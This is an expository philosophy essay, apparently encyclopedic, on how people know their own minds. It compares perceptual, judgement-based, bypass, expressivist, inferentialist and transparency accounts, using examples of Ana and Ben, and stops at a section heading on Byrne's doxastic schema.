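Step 2 seems plausible when Ben is looking at a shopping bag, but less so when he meets Ana in the street and realises at once that she is angry. McNeill stresses how common such moments are in *Expressions, Looks and Others' Minds*. People can sometimes even tell that only one of two people behaving similarly is really angry. When asked how they knew, they may only be able to say that "there was just something about her".

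Knowing without effort that someone is angry doesn't show that one *saw* the anger. McNeill notes that a colour-blind person with the right background information might know without effort that a book is red, and nobody would call that a central case of perceptual knowledge. On a popular view, Ben sees Ana's expression and thereby comes to know that she is angry. On the boldest view, which few philosophers accept, he sees her anger itself, much as he would see the colour of a book. McNeill tentatively defends the boldest view, partly because people can sometimes detect the anger behind a smile meant to hide it.

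Quassim Cassam has defended a position between these two, which Gomes, in *Other Minds and Perceived Identity*, sets out and criticises. Cassam relies on Fred Dretske's account of what it takes to see *that* something is the case. Ben sees that Ana is angry only if:

1. Ana is angry.
2. Ben sees Ana.
3. In these conditions, Ana would not look the way she does unless she were angry.
4. Ben believes that the conditions are like this, and takes her to be angry.

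Ben can see that Ana is angry without seeing her anger, just as people can see that a piece of metal is hot without seeing its heat. A sceptic may object that a philosophical zombie, which looks and acts like a person but feels nothing, would look exactly the same. Cassam replies that Ben only has to *believe* that condition 3 holds. If he doesn't know that it holds, he doesn't know that he sees that Ana is angry, but he may still see that she is.

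Whether Ben has inferred that Ana is angry depends on the role of his belief in condition 4. If it serves as a premise, he has made the inference, but too quickly to notice. If it is only a background belief, like the belief that the lighting is normal when he looks at a book, he may not have inferred anything. *Seeing the anger in someone's face* describes a view of Mitchell Green's that makes inference even harder to distinguish from perception. On this view, seeing a "facial signature" of anger both justifies an inference, perhaps an unconscious one, to the anger and enables the onlooker to perceive it.

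Suppose that Ben does see, without inference, that Ana is angry. Ana would ordinarily still be better placed than he is to know whether she is angry. McNeill accepts that people can take a friend to be angry when she is only concentrating hard, and Ana is much less likely to make that mistake about herself. If neither of them has made an inference, the absence of inference can't explain why she is better placed.

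A defender of this explanation could limit it to beliefs, since the belief that the shop is closed does not show on the face as anger does. But Ben can ask Ana what she believes. Tyler Burge has argued that people are entitled to accept what others tell them without first reasoning that the speaker is reliable. If he is right, Ben can learn what Ana believes without inference, although he still depends on her being right about her own beliefs.

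Gomes also raises a problem for making the contrast between Ana and Ben too sharp. If Ana says without evidence that she is angry, and Ben says it of her on the basis of her scowl, we need a reason to think that they are applying the same concept. Ryle could easily give one, because he thought that people find out about themselves and others in much the same way. Anyone who thinks that the two ways are fundamentally different needs another reason. Cassam suggests that a person who is angry can see that someone else is in the same state. Gomes objects that she would then have to see *herself* as someone who is angry, and that vision doesn't present people to themselves in that way.

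### Would Ana notice an inference?

The main evidence for step 1 is that Ana isn't aware of making any inference. This evidence is weak, because she wouldn't notice a fast, unconscious inference.

In *Is Introspection Inferential?*, Aydede (2002) considers how such an inference might work for experiences before rejecting the idea. Suppose Ana has learned, partly by watching other people, that beliefs about colour usually come from sight. She is aware that she has just come to believe that a ball is red, and that she didn't reason her way to this belief. She concludes that she is seeing something red. Aydede grants that this could happen "very fast and reliably".

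He objects that the method requires Ana to know already that she has the new belief and that she didn't infer it. If she can keep track of that much without inference, he sees no reason why she couldn't keep track of the experience too. The method would also fail for shape, since she can't tell from the belief that a ball is round whether she saw the ball or felt it. It also gets the order wrong for pain, since people usually notice a pain and then suppose that they have hurt themselves.

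Aydede's most important objection is that this inference would deprive Ana of her authority. Anyone who knew that she had just come to believe, without inference, that the ball is red could draw the conclusion as well as she could. This seems right, but Ana usually knows that premise about herself and Ben seldom does. She would therefore still have an advantage, which would come from her access to the premise. How she knows the premise would still need to be explained.

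One way to detect a hidden inference is to remove its premise. If Ben learns that Ana's sister hung up the bag, he will become less confident that Ana believes the shop is closed. Ana will stay just as confident that she believes it. If somebody convinced her that the shop was open, she would stop saying "I believe that it's closed". But she would also stop believing it, so the test can't distinguish Byrne's inference from no inference at all.

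Some philosophers reject step 1. Cassam (2017), in *What asymmetry?*, argues that standard accounts exaggerate the difference between self-knowledge and knowledge of others, and emphasises how much both depend on inference and interpretation. *Knowledge, Belief, and the Asymmetry Thesis* draws on psychology to argue that people's knowledge of their own beliefs isn't as different in kind as philosophers generally suppose. But according to *Review of Self-Knowledge for Humans by Quassim Cassam* (2016), the idea that people acquire self-knowledge by inference has had advocates but has never been mainstream.

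Even if Ana makes no inference, we still need to explain how she knows her own mind. Paul Boghossian objects that self-knowledge based on nothing would not be truly privileged. Several philosophers who agree that she doesn't infer therefore propose something else that supports her self-ascription.

### A judgement as a reason

When Ben asks his question, Ana considers the shop and judges that it is closed. According to Christopher Peacocke, this conscious judgement gives her a reason to think she has the standing belief that it is closed. She doesn't have to notice the judgement and infer the belief from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the judgement to an itch, which can be a reason to scratch even without any further awareness of the itch.

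Peacocke considers the step from judging something to believing that one believes it rational, because making a judgement is "the fundamental way to form a belief". A conscious memory that the shop is closed can play the same role, because remembering something also involves believing it. Sarah Paul extends the account to intentions. If Ana decides to bake her own bread, her decision gives her a reason to believe that she intends to, since people who decide to do something normally intend to do it.

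This account partly explains why Ana is more secure than Ben. Her judgement is much more closely connected with her belief than the bag is. The judgement is also available to her as a reason without any investigation, while Ben would have to find out that she had made it. But the connection between judgement and belief can fail. Suppose Ana reads a notice on Monday and judges that the shop will be closed all week, but the judgement doesn't produce the belief, and ten minutes later she sets off for the shop to buy bread. If she told Ben in between that she believed the shop was closed, she was wrong about what she believed, and he may realise this before she does.

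Nico Silins gives another argument that judgements supply reasons of this kind. Suppose Ana judges, "The shop is closed, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves could be true, yet the judgement is irrational. Silins argues that the judgement could be perfectly rational if judging that the shop is closed gave her no justification for thinking that she believes it. At most, the argument shows that she has a justification, not that she uses it when she answers Ben or that it is better than his.

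Annalisa Coliva objects that judgements aren't accessible enough to serve as reasons for self-ascriptions. The thought *things will look up* might be a judgement or merely a wish, and in her view the thinker can't tell which from how it feels. Conor McHugh replies that judging does have a characteristic feel, which is present when people have ordinary self-knowledge.

Peacocke needs McHugh's reply unless something other than how judgements feel makes a thinker respond to them and not to wishes. This is so even though an itch is a reason to scratch for someone who can't tell itches from tickles. Suppose that Ana went from wishing that the shop were closed to "I believe that it's closed" as readily as from judging that it is. Her self-ascription would then be unreasonable even when it started from a judgement. If she responds to how judgements feel, McHugh has to be right about the feel. If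 a mechanism sorts her thoughts by their causes and effects, its reliability explains her security, and Peacocke's account would then look rather like the inner sense theories that he criticises for leaving out reasons.

### One basis for two beliefs

Suppose Ana walks past the shop and sees a "Closed" sign on the door. Her visual experience is her basis for believing that the shop is closed. Jordi Fernández holds that the same experience can also be her basis for believing that she *believes* it is closed, so her self-ascription doesn't depend on her judgement or her belief. He calls this the *bypass model*, because the self-ascription bypasses the belief it is about. In Nichols and Stich's theory, by contrast, the belief causes the self-ascription.

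Fernández describes the resulting justification as partly internalist, because Ana has access to her basis (she seems to see the sign). It is also partly externalist, because her self-ascription is warranted because such experiences tend to go together with the corresponding belief, even if she has never thought about that connection.

The model explains peculiar access because only Ana can base a belief directly on her own experience. To explain privileged access, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that others must infer what she believes, while she need not. But this addition repeats the original no-inference account, so it has the same problem with step 3.

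The correlation between experience and belief explains more. Suppose that 95% of the times Ana sees the sign, she comes to believe that the shop is closed. If she uses the bypass, she will be right about her belief 95% of the time. If Ben watches her look at the door and thinks "she has seen the sign, so she believes that it's closed", he relies on the same correlation, but he may also be wrong about what she saw. If he is right about that 90% of the time, both parts of his reasoning will be correct only about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855). Ana does better because she has her experience to go on, while Ben has to guess at it. A clearer view of where she was looking would remove most of the difference, even though he would still be inferring what she believes.

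The model is harder to defend when Ana distrusts what she sees. Suppose she knows that the owner often forgets to turn the sign round, so when she sees "Closed" she doesn't believe it. The owner's forgetfulness is a good reason to doubt that the shop is closed, but not obviously a reason to doubt that *she believes* it is closed. We therefore need some other explanation of why her experience doesn't lead her to ascribe that belief to herself. If the explanation is that she doesn't have the belief, then her self-ascriptions depend on her beliefs rather than bypassing them.

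Fernández could reply that Ana's basis is the experience together with the absence of any reason to doubt it. This combination is a much better guide to what she believes than the experience alone. However, it is less clear that she has access to both parts, as the internalist half of the theory requires.

Forgotten evidence is less of a problem. Ana may not know where she learned that the shop closes on Mondays, but she still seems to remember that it does, and both beliefs could be based on this apparent memory.

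### Statements that come straight from the state

Expressivists start from what people say about themselves. When someone stubs her toe and says "I'm in pain", expressivists think that her statement can come from the pain as directly as a wince or a cry of "ouch!" does. Following Ryle, philosophers call such a statement an *avowal*. The speaker doesn't rely on evidence, or first judge that she is in pain and then report that judgement. Another person can also say that she is in pain, but that statement doesn't express her pain.

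The most radical form of expressivism, sometimes attributed to Wittgenstein, treats avowals as neither true nor false. "I'm in pain" would express no more knowledge than a wince, so the speaker would have no advantage in knowledge for a theory to explain. But if Ben responds to Ana's "I'm in pain" with "yes, she is", he seems to be agreeing with a claim that could have been false. *Introduction to Knowing Our Own Minds* (2000) reports that Wright examined an expressive reading of this kind, partly repaired it, and still found it useless for his purpose.

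Dorit Bar-On's *neo-expressivism* allows that avowals can be true or false. In her view, when Ana says "I'm in pain", she makes a statement about herself and also directly expresses her pain. This is meant to explain first-person authority. Ana doesn't base her avowal on a judgement or evidence that a listener could question, so it would ordinarily be odd for the listener to ask whether what she feels is really pain. David Finkelstein similarly compares an avowal of happiness with a smile. He thinks the avowal makes sense in light of the happiness, much as a dog's moaning makes sense in light of its pain.

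But Ben's deference is distinct from Ana's knowledge. Winokur (2021), in *Knowing and Expressing Ourselves*, defends neo-expressivism about authority and holds that self-ascriptions have this authority whether or not the speaker has privileged self-knowledge. He explains the knowledge itself with a constitutive account. Parrott, in *Expressing First-Person Authority*, also explains deference without appealing to superior knowledge. He argues that people defer to self-ascriptions differently from how they defer to experts, and he attributes the difference to the speaker's agency.

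Paul Snowdon complains that philosophers in this tradition study avowals when they should be studying self-knowledge directly. Wright answers that starting with avowals leaves more explanations open. If we ask why people defer to one another's avowals, the answer could be a cognitive advantage, the nature of expression, or a basic feature of the language with no further explanation. If we ask why people know their own minds best, only a cognitive advantage seems the right sort of answer. This fairly defends the starting point, but Ana's privileged access is an advantage in knowledge, so an expressivist who wants to explain it still has to answer Wright's second question.

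Bar-On thinks that avowals can represent privileged self-knowledge, and she offers several accounts of how, without committing herself to one. On one account, avowals are, "when true", grounded in the states they ascribe. When Ana is in pain and says so, her pain would both justify her avowal and be her reason for making it. But a justification that she has only when her avowal is true can't explain why her avowals are usually true.

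The word "express" is ambiguous, which makes this harder to see. McNeill points out that in one sense a person can express anger only if she is angry, while in another a contented actor can express anger on stage. Suppose Gertler's fraternity pledge cries out "I'm in pain!" when he feels the icicle. If he expresses pain only as an actor might, then expressing a state doesn't guarantee that one is in it. If expressing pain requires being in pain, then he didn't express pain, and expressions of pain are never mistaken, but only because the mistakes don't count as expressions. In either case, Ana's security depends on the reliability of a causal route, that is, on how often a sincere "I'm in pain" comes from pain.

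Lucy Campbell thinks that people defer to a speaker about her own mind because the speaker knows it. On Campbell's account, to know a fact is to be able to respond to it rationally or to operate with it. Ana knows that she wants water if she can respond to her desire by pouring a glass, by changing her route to pass a fountain, or by saying "I want some water". The statement expresses first-person knowledge if it is a direct and rational response to the desire. Ben can respond to the same desire by handing her a glass, but he first needs evidence that she has it, and that evidence may mislead him. Campbell thinks Ana is in a better position than Ben because she doesn't need such evidence.

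Campbell's account depends on the word "rational". A thirsty dog that goes to its bowl also responds to its desire, but Campbell doesn't count this as self-knowledge. If a rational response is just a justified one, she has assumed the advantage she wants to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question what else a rational response could be.

Expressivism also seems to fit pains better than beliefs. Wright once distinguished "phenomenal" avowals, such as "I have a headache", from "attitudinal" ones, such as "I believe that term ends on the 27th", though he has since accepted that the classification needs work. He wrote that a phenomenal avowal is guaranteed to be true if the speaker understands it and makes it sincerely. It is harder to see how expression could give Ana comparable security about her belief. When she stays at home because the shop is closed,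 she is responding to what she takes to be a fact about the shop, and a small child with no concept of belief could do the same. She could also express her belief by saying "the shop is closed", which isn't a self-ascription. Saying "I believe that the shop is closed" takes something more, and the comparison with wincing doesn't explain what that is.

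## Self-knowledge as inference from evidence about oneself

*Inferentialism* is the view that people know their own attitudes by inferring them. Even if Ana has to infer what she believes, as Ben does, she may do it better because she may have more evidence of the kind he has, or evidence of a kind he can't get. In the versions of inferentialism that descend from Gilbert Ryle, the evidence consists of facts about the thinker herself, such as what she says, does and feels.

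### Always being there

Ryle thought that Ana learns about herself much as she learns about Ben, and that she knows herself better than Ben knows her mainly because she is always present to observe herself. The extra evidence could be a real advantage. If signs of Ana's state of mind are independent and each is right 80% of the time, Ben will be right about 90% of the time by going with the majority of three signs, and Ana about 98% of the time by going with the majority of nine.

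But the signs have to be independent, and Ana's often won't be. If she is staying in because she is tired, her tiredness explains both why her bag is on the hook and why her supper is out of tins. Also, a lodger who followed her around all day would end up knowing her mind as well as she does.

Behaviour also often comes too late to serve as evidence. Suppose Ana read the notice on the shop door a second ago. She has done nothing yet that would reveal her new belief, but she could already tell Ben that she has it. Donald Davidson rejected Ryle's view for this reason, writing, "Normally I know what I believe before I speak or act" (quoted in Cassam).

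Ryle gives a partial answer in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where he writes that we eavesdrop on our own silent monologues as well as on what we say aloud. He insists that "there is nothing intrinsically proprietary about this activity", since people can listen to one another too, but he admits that he cannot overhear anybody else's silent monologue. Ana therefore has evidence that the lodger can't get, however closely he follows her. Later inferentialists rely mostly on this kind of private evidence.

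### Working out what one wants

In *Knowing What One Wants*, Lawlor (2009) describes Katherine, a young mother standing by her son's crib, who is startled to hear the words "have another" in her head. They might be an instruction, a question, or the answer to a question she has been considering without quite noticing. Whatever they are, they don't settle whether she wants a second child.

Katherine begins to notice what else goes through her mind. As she puts away clothes that her son has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn. When an acquaintance reveals that she is pregnant, Katherine feels something that could be envy. She even likes imagining the crying and the night feeds. She tries saying "I think I want another" to see whether she resists it. She may then realise that every child she imagines is just like her son, which suggests a different explanation, that perhaps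 she wants to have him all over again rather than have a second child.

Lawlor calls this method *causal self-interpretation*, and calls the words, images and feelings internal promptings. Katherine treats these promptings as effects and infers the desire that best explains them. She asks why she keeps thinking about babies, not whether it would be reasonable to want one. She also has to explain many promptings together. If she decides that what she felt wasn't envy after all, she has less reason to think that she wants a child.

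Two signs suggest that she has found the right answer. The desire explains her earlier imaginings, and ascribing it to herself changes the later ones, which shift from "do I want this?" to "how might we?". Lawlor treats neither sign as proof, because some people find it so uncomfortable not to know what they want that they cling to the first answer they think of. The second sign seems weaker, because telling oneself that one wants a child could produce hopeful daydreams whether or not one wanted a child before. It couldn't have produced the earlier imaginings, which the first sign relies on.

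Lawlor also speculates that desires cause images because attention is limited, and people are more likely to act on a desire if it causes images that catch and hold their attention.

On this account, Katherine knows more than a friend does because she has evidence he lacks. He may notice that she hasn't given the baby clothes away, but he can't see what she imagines. If she described all of it to him, he could make the same inference, and might make it better, since he has less at stake. Her advantage comes from having the promptings, though skill in interpreting them could add to it.

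### Carruthers's theory

Katherine's inference is slow and at least partly conscious. Peter Carruthers thinks that a fast, unconscious inference produces people's knowledge of their own judgements and decisions too. His *interpretive sensory-access theory*, which he set out in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), has four main parts:

1. People have a single mind-reading system, which they use on themselves as well as on others. Carruthers's hypothesis is that it evolved for dealing with other people and only later took on the job of self-knowledge.
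2. The system takes in sensory data. Ana's data include what she sees and hears, and also her mental images and inner speech.
3. The system interprets these data in the light of her circumstances, her behaviour and what has recently been on her mind.
4. The output is a self-ascription, such as "I've decided to stay in".

Suppose that Ben asks about the shop and the words "closed today" run through Ana's head. The words alone don't specify what is closed, or whether she is making a judgement, remembering a sign or wondering. Her mind-reading system infers both from context, since Ben has just mentioned the shop and she has made no move to fetch her coat. She is aware only of the result, that she thinks the shop is closed. If she said the same words aloud, Ben would interpret them in much the same way, but with less evidence.

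Nichols and Stich's Monitoring Mechanism copies the belief itself, whereas Carruthers's system has access only to sensory traces of it. Misleading traces should therefore lead Ana to misjudge her own attitudes, just as they would mislead an onlooker. Carruthers thinks that this happens often and that people then confabulate, but experiments are needed to determine whether he is right.

Winokur lists Carruthers among the philosophers who deny that people have privileged or peculiar access to attitudes such as beliefs. But in *Assertion and Transparent Self-Knowledge*, Marcus and Schwenkler quote Carruthers as saying that people almost always have far more evidence about themselves than about others. If people use this evidence well, they have privileged access by Byrne's comparative definition. Whether they have peculiar access depends on what counts as the same method. Anyone can use the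 method of interpreting sensory evidence about Ana, but only Ana can apply it to her inner speech without being told about that speech.

In *Do we know what we think before saying it to ourselves?*, Jorba raises a problem for theories on which people infer their thoughts from inner speech. People also think in pictures and spatial layouts, and some report little or no inner speech. Carruthers can reply that images and feelings are sensory data too, but his theory then requires every thought that people readily ascribe to themselves to leave a sensory trace. It also suggests that people with little inner speech should know their own thoughts less well, unless other sensory traces compensate.

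### Finding the words

For Carruthers, inner speech is material to interpret. Salje (2025), in *Saying what one thinks*, describes people who also use it to find words for a thought. A woman choosing fruit in a supermarket has a sudden thought that makes her sad, but she can't say what it is. It has something to do with a friend she talked to that morning and the friend's job. She asks herself whether she is getting bored with always having the same conversation, which is close but not right. Then she remembers a look her friend gave her as they parted, and the words come to her. Her friend is deeply unhappy at work, and won't do anything about it because she thinks she is only grumbling.

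Salje proposes that the woman had difficulty putting her thought into words because it was at first a jumble of associated contents and didn't yet have a form that a sentence could express. Missing vocabulary can't explain the difficulty, since all the words are ordinary. She had to shape the thought by trying out sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Salje holds that this process creates new thoughts, and that the thinker comes to know both these and the one she started with.

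It is easier to see how she could know the new thoughts. If the original was a jumble, no sentence could simply match it, and her relief at finding the words might show only that she likes them. But she rejected her first attempt, so she seems to have had some grasp of the thought before she could state it. Katherine, too, may try out a self-ascription and then say "No, that's not it". An inferentialist can treat this sense of fit as another feeling to interpret, but then Katherine has to know that she has it.

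### How does she know the evidence?

Cassam's inferentialism is mainly about standing attitudes, such as Katherine's desire for a child. In *Knowing Your Evidence*, a draft chapter of his book *Self-Knowledge for Humans*, he accepts that the theory is incomplete unless it also explains how we know the evidence from which we infer these attitudes. Someone who infers from droppings and half-eaten pig food that there is a pig nearby has to know about the droppings and the food, whereas someone who sees the pig doesn't have to know anything about her visual experience. Katherine is like the person who infers, because she can't consciously infer her desire from a yearning unless she knows that she is yearning.

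If a person infers the evidence about herself from further evidence, she must know that further evidence too, which threatens a regress. If she knows the evidence about herself without inference, the theory depends on the kind of access it seemed to make unnecessary.

Some inferentialists could accept the second option and say that people infer their standing attitudes from promptings they know without inference. This hybrid view is coherent, but it relies on acquaintance or inner sense to explain the most important part of Katherine's advantage, her access to the promptings.

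Cassam rejects the hybrid view because he thinks people have to interpret most of the promptings too. A yearning for another child has no feel that distinguishes it from every other yearning. Katherine identifies it partly from the images that come with it and partly from knowing that she has been considering another child. In Cassam's version of the story, she says "I want another one" to herself as she folds her son's clothes. Those words could mean almost anything out of context, but the context makes her meaning so obvious that she doesn't notice she is interpreting them.

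One might object that the context only enables Katherine to understand her feeling and isn't a premise. To recognise a pig, for example, a person may need to know that pigs are animals, but she doesn't infer from this that there is a pig in front of her. Cassam replies that the fact that pigs are animals is no evidence that a pig is present, whereas the fact that Katherine has had children on her mind is some evidence that she is yearning for a child.

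He seems right about yearnings, but the more promptings Katherine has to infer, the more serious the regress becomes. Cassam replies in part that internal promptings aren't the only evidence. A person who finds herself doing a dull job for little pay may infer that she must be enjoying it, and she doesn't need to interpret her feelings to know what job she is doing. Cassam also allows that people may know simple sensations, such as pain, without inference. The chain of evidence could therefore end either with facts like these about what a person is doing or with simple sensations.

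Each of these ways of stopping the regress has a drawback. Katherine's friends can see what she does, so if the chain ends in her behaviour, her only advantage over them is that she has observed more of it. If it ends in private sensations, she has an advantage that her friends can't overcome by watching her, but that advantage depends on her knowing the sensations without inference.

Carruthers can also avoid the regress another way, since the requirement that a person know her evidence is most plausible for conscious inference. Ana's mind-reading system could take in her inner speech without her first forming any belief about it, much as vision uses signals from the retina that most people know nothing about. If the system is reliable, its output counts as knowledge by externalist standards, and no regress starts. But Ana's inner speech presumably reaches her mind-reading system and not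 Ben's because the speech and the system are both in her brain, which is also how inner sense theorists explain her access to her beliefs. A wire that carried her inner speech to Ben's system would remove this advantage too.

### Alienation

Richard Moran objects that self-knowledge by inference would leave something out even if it were perfectly reliable. He imagines a woman who learns from someone else that she feels betrayed, and doesn't doubt it. He says that unless she can endorse or reject the feeling, and doing so affects what she feels, the information "may as well be about some other person". More evidence wouldn't help, however private. Moran thinks people ordinarily know their attitudes by making up their minds.

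Lawlor replies that Moran confuses knowing what one wants with knowing what *to* want. Katherine can ask whether she wants a child without asking whether having one would be wise. She might find that she wants one and still decide against it. This is a good reply for desires, since people often have desires they don't endorse. It is less convincing for beliefs. Ana might conclude from her behaviour that she believes the shop is closed, while seeing no reason to think it is. She would have learned something about herself, but she would hardly be in the ordinary position of someone who believes it.

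Marcus and Schwenkler make this worry more precise. They imagine a man who has repressed his belief that he had an unhappy childhood. In one version, a skilled therapist tells him that he has this belief. In another, he works it out himself, after noticing that he gets distracted whenever someone asks about his childhood and that, although he is a film buff, he never feels like seeing films about difficult childhoods. He now knows what he believes, partly from evidence that only he has. He can honestly say "I believe that I had an unhappy childhood". But according to Marcus and Schwenkler, he still can't honestly say "I had an unhappy childhood", because his evidence is about his mind, not his childhood.

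They compare him with Silas, who believes there is an elephant in his bathtub and phones his psychiatrist to get rid of the belief. Zoe has the same belief but phones the zookeeper to get rid of the elephant. When Ana tells Ben that the shop is closed, she is like Zoe. Marcus and Schwenkler hold that she couldn't say this honestly without grasping that she believes it, and conclude that this grasp doesn't rest on evidence.

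An inferentialist can deny that Ana's honesty depends on a belief about herself. Perhaps she just acts on her belief about the shop, as a small child without the concept of belief could, and works out that she has it only when Ben asks. On this view, the man can't speak honestly about his childhood because he has repressed his belief, not because he inferred that he has it. Marcus and Schwenkler would answer that a speaker can't follow the rule "assert only what you believe" unless she can tell what she believes. That is plausible for someone who follows the rule deliberately, but less so for someone who is honest without thinking about it.

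Neither version of the objection shows that inference is insecure. The repressed man could be right about his beliefs more often than anyone else is and still feel alienated from them. He would then have privileged access, even if he lacked something else that people usually have.

### No evidence in view

When Ben asks Ana what she believes, she doesn't seem to consult any evidence. Paul Boghossian gives the example of a passing thought that even lousy composers sometimes write great arias. You know at once that you had this thought, before it could have affected your behaviour.

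Cassam replies that inferences can be unconscious and that the evidence needn't be behaviour. He also notes that the example concerns a passing thought, so it doesn't show that anyone knows a standing belief in this way. He adds that the way a belief seems to arise doesn't reveal what justifies it, since someone could arrive at a belief without reasoning and still depend on other beliefs to justify it.

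These replies show that the appearance of immediacy isn't decisive, but they don't identify Ana's evidence. The best candidate is probably the conscious judgement that Peacocke treats as a reason. But she has to know that she is making this judgement before she can use it as a premise in conscious reasoning.

Unconscious inference also suits some inferentialists better than others. Carruthers needs only a reliable system, but Lawlor's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, suits internalists because it relies on evidence that the thinker can access. If Ana's evidence were hidden from her, Lawlor's account would lose this advantage in the cases where people answer most easily. Asked how she knows that she believes the shop is closed, Ana would probably say that it is Sunday, which is evidence about the shop rather than about herself.

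### Where the view fits

*Knowing Beliefs, Seeking Causes* (Lawlor 2008) limits its account of causal self-interpretation to beliefs that take some effort to identify. It sets aside effortless cases, such as knowing that one believes one is awake. Owen, for example, comes away from a conversation with an associate feeling irritated and keeps replaying the man's posture and tone of voice. He concludes that he believes the man was dismissive. His irritation and his replaying of the scene are evidence that he has this belief, whereas the man's posture and tone are evidence that it is true.

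These two kinds of evidence can conflict. Cora has every reason to think that blue-eyed people are as intelligent as anyone else, and if she considered only those reasons, she would say that she believes it. But she reacts badly to blue-eyed people and tends to treat them as inferior. Lawlor concludes that Cora believes they are inferior, and that she can find this out only from the effects of her belief. One might say instead that Cora is divided and doesn't fully believe either thing. On either view, she would miss something important about herself if she considered only the evidence about blue-eyed people.

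Inferentialism is therefore plausible for prejudices, complicated emotions and desires like Katherine's. It is least plausible for pain. Cassam points out that people are sometimes unsure whether to call a sensation pain, and that learning its cause can help them decide, but someone who stubs her toe doesn't seem to need this help. Simple desires are also difficult for the view. Shoemaker suggests that a rational person who wants something will say yes to "Shall I give you this?" and, if she has the concept of desire, to "Do you want it?" Lawlor objects that Katherine couldn't answer "Shall I give you another child?" without interpreting the thoughts and feelings that the question provoked. But if Ben offered Ana a glass of water when she was thirsty, she would have very little to interpret. The same would be true if he asked whether she thought the shop was closed.

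Inferentialism has trouble explaining privileged access, because people's advantage in knowing their own minds seems largest in the cases the theory explains worst. Ana is in a far better position than Ben to know that she is thirsty. Cora may have no such advantage over her friends, who can see how she treats blue-eyed people and may recognise her prejudice before she does.

Lawlor can accept this, because she presents causal self-interpretation as only one of several ways people know what they want. But she must then explain when people interpret themselves and when they use another method, which is the same demand that Carruthers makes of inner sense theorists.

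## Self-knowledge as inference from facts about the world

Gareth Evans thought that people ordinarily answer questions about their own beliefs by considering facts about the world. Suppose Ben asks Ana whether she believes the shop is closed, and she says yes, because it is Sunday. She may seem to have answered the wrong question, since Ben asked about her mind and she told him about the day of the week. But in *The Varieties of Reference*, published posthumously in 1982, Evans wrote that if someone asks whether he thinks there will be a third world war, he must attend to "precisely the same outward phenomena" as if the question were whether there will be one.

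This is the *transparency method*, in which a person answers the question "do I believe that p?" for any statement p by considering whether p is true. The name suggests that Ana looks through her belief at the shop, as if through a window.

Evans's "must" is too strong. Gertler (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, points out that someone could also answer by remembering that they told a friend that morning that war was coming. The example may also mislead, because questions about what people think are often meant as questions about the world. Barnett, in *Inferential Justification and the Transparency of Belief*, gives the example of a stranger who asks "Do you know how to get to Washington Square Park?" and wants directions rather than a report on anyone's knowledge. Ben, too, may only want bread. But Ana would probably still think about the shop if he made clear that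 he wanted to know her opinion.

Even if Evans described correctly what Ana attends to, he didn't explain how thinking about a shop could tell her anything about herself.

### Dretske: what one thinks and that one thinks it

Fred Dretske's later work gives a partial answer by distinguishing knowing *what* one thinks from knowing *that one thinks* it, as Roche and Roche explain in *Authority without privilege*. When Ana consciously thinks that the shop is closed, she is aware of the proposition *the shop is closed*. According to Dretske, this awareness gives her a privileged way of knowing that she thinks the shop is closed and not, say, that the bank is closed, but no privileged way of knowing that she *thinks* it rather than merely hopes or fears it.

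Dretske imagines that a journal has promised to publish whatever he writes. He can find out what it will publish by looking at his own page. But he can't learn from the page that the journal will publish it. He knows that only because of the promise. Similarly, he says, there is "nothing about what you think that indicates you think it".

Roche and Roche object that the two halves of this view conflict. If a proposition indicates nothing about Ana, it is hard to see how her awareness of it could rule out her thinking something else. She might be aware of *the shop is closed* because she is considering it, while actually thinking that the shop is open. Dretske's page helps him only because he already knows that the journal will print what is on it. Roche and Roche suggest that a follower of Dretske should give up the privileged way of knowing and say only that people are authorities on their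 thoughts.

Dretske's view also leaves most of Ben's question unanswered. Ben asked whether Ana believes that the shop is closed, rather than, for example, hopes that it is, and the belief and the hope would have the same content.

### Byrne's schema

Alex Byrne thinks that Ana can learn that she has the belief, as well as what it is about, by inferring it from a fact about the shop. His half of Byrne and Boyle uses a pattern from André Gallois called the *doxastic schema* ("doxastic" means "to do with belief"):

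> p
>
> So, I believe that p.

In *Knowing What One Believes*, Roche explains why it matters that the premise is *neutral*, meaning it doesn't mention the thinker's own mental states. To follow the rule "if you are angry, believe that your blood pressure is elevated", a person must already know that she is angry, whereas Ana can use Byrne's schema just by thinking about the shop. Her premise isn't about her own mental states, so she avoids the regress that threatened inferentialist accounts starting from inner speech and feelings.

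The schema looks like a terrible argument. Countless things are true that Ana doesn't believe, so "the shop is closed" neither entails nor makes it likely that she believes it. But it has an unusual property:

1. Ana infers "I believe that the shop is closed" from "the shop is closed".
2. Nobody can infer anything from a premise without believing the premise. If Ana only imagined or hoped that the shop was closed, she wouldn't draw conclusions from it about how things are.
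3. So Ana believes that the shop is closed.
4. That is exactly what her conclusion says, so her conclusion is true.

None of these steps requires the shop to be closed. Ana remembers that it is Sunday, judges that the shop is closed, and infers that she believes it is closed. If the shop is closed, her premise and her conclusion are both true. If the owner has decided to open this Sunday and Ana hasn't heard, her premise is false, but her conclusion is still true because she does believe that the shop is closed.

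Byrne calls the schema *strongly self-verifying* because the conclusion is true even when the premise is false. He contrasts it with "p, so I know that p", whose conclusion is true if the thinker knows the premise but false if the premise is false. A third pattern, "p, so Ben believes that p", is less reliable than either because its conclusion can be false even when the thinker knows the premise.

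| | "I believe that it's closed" | "I know that it's closed" | "Ben believes that it's closed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop closed, and Ana knows it | True | True | True only if Ben happens to think so |
| Shop open, but Ana thinks it is closed | True | False | True only if Ben happens to think so |

The inference about Ben fails because step 2 guarantees only that the person making the inference believes the premise, and that person is still Ana. Suppose she forms opinions about ten shops, eight of them correct, and Ben shares six of her opinions. She will be right about her own beliefs all ten times if she applies the schema to herself, but right about Ben's beliefs only six times if she applies the version about him.

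Byrne uses this difference to explain both peculiar and privileged access. Ana has peculiar access to her beliefs because the method reveals only the user's own beliefs. She has privileged access to them because the method is strongly self-verifying, while her ways of finding out what Ben believes are not.

Ana's conclusion is secure because she couldn't have started from that premise without being in the state that the conclusion ascribes to her. The number of steps matters little. Byrne mentions that the reasoning is as short as reasoning can be, but only to address the minor worry that Ana might lose her belief about the shop before she finishes the inference.

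### Does concluding amount to believing?

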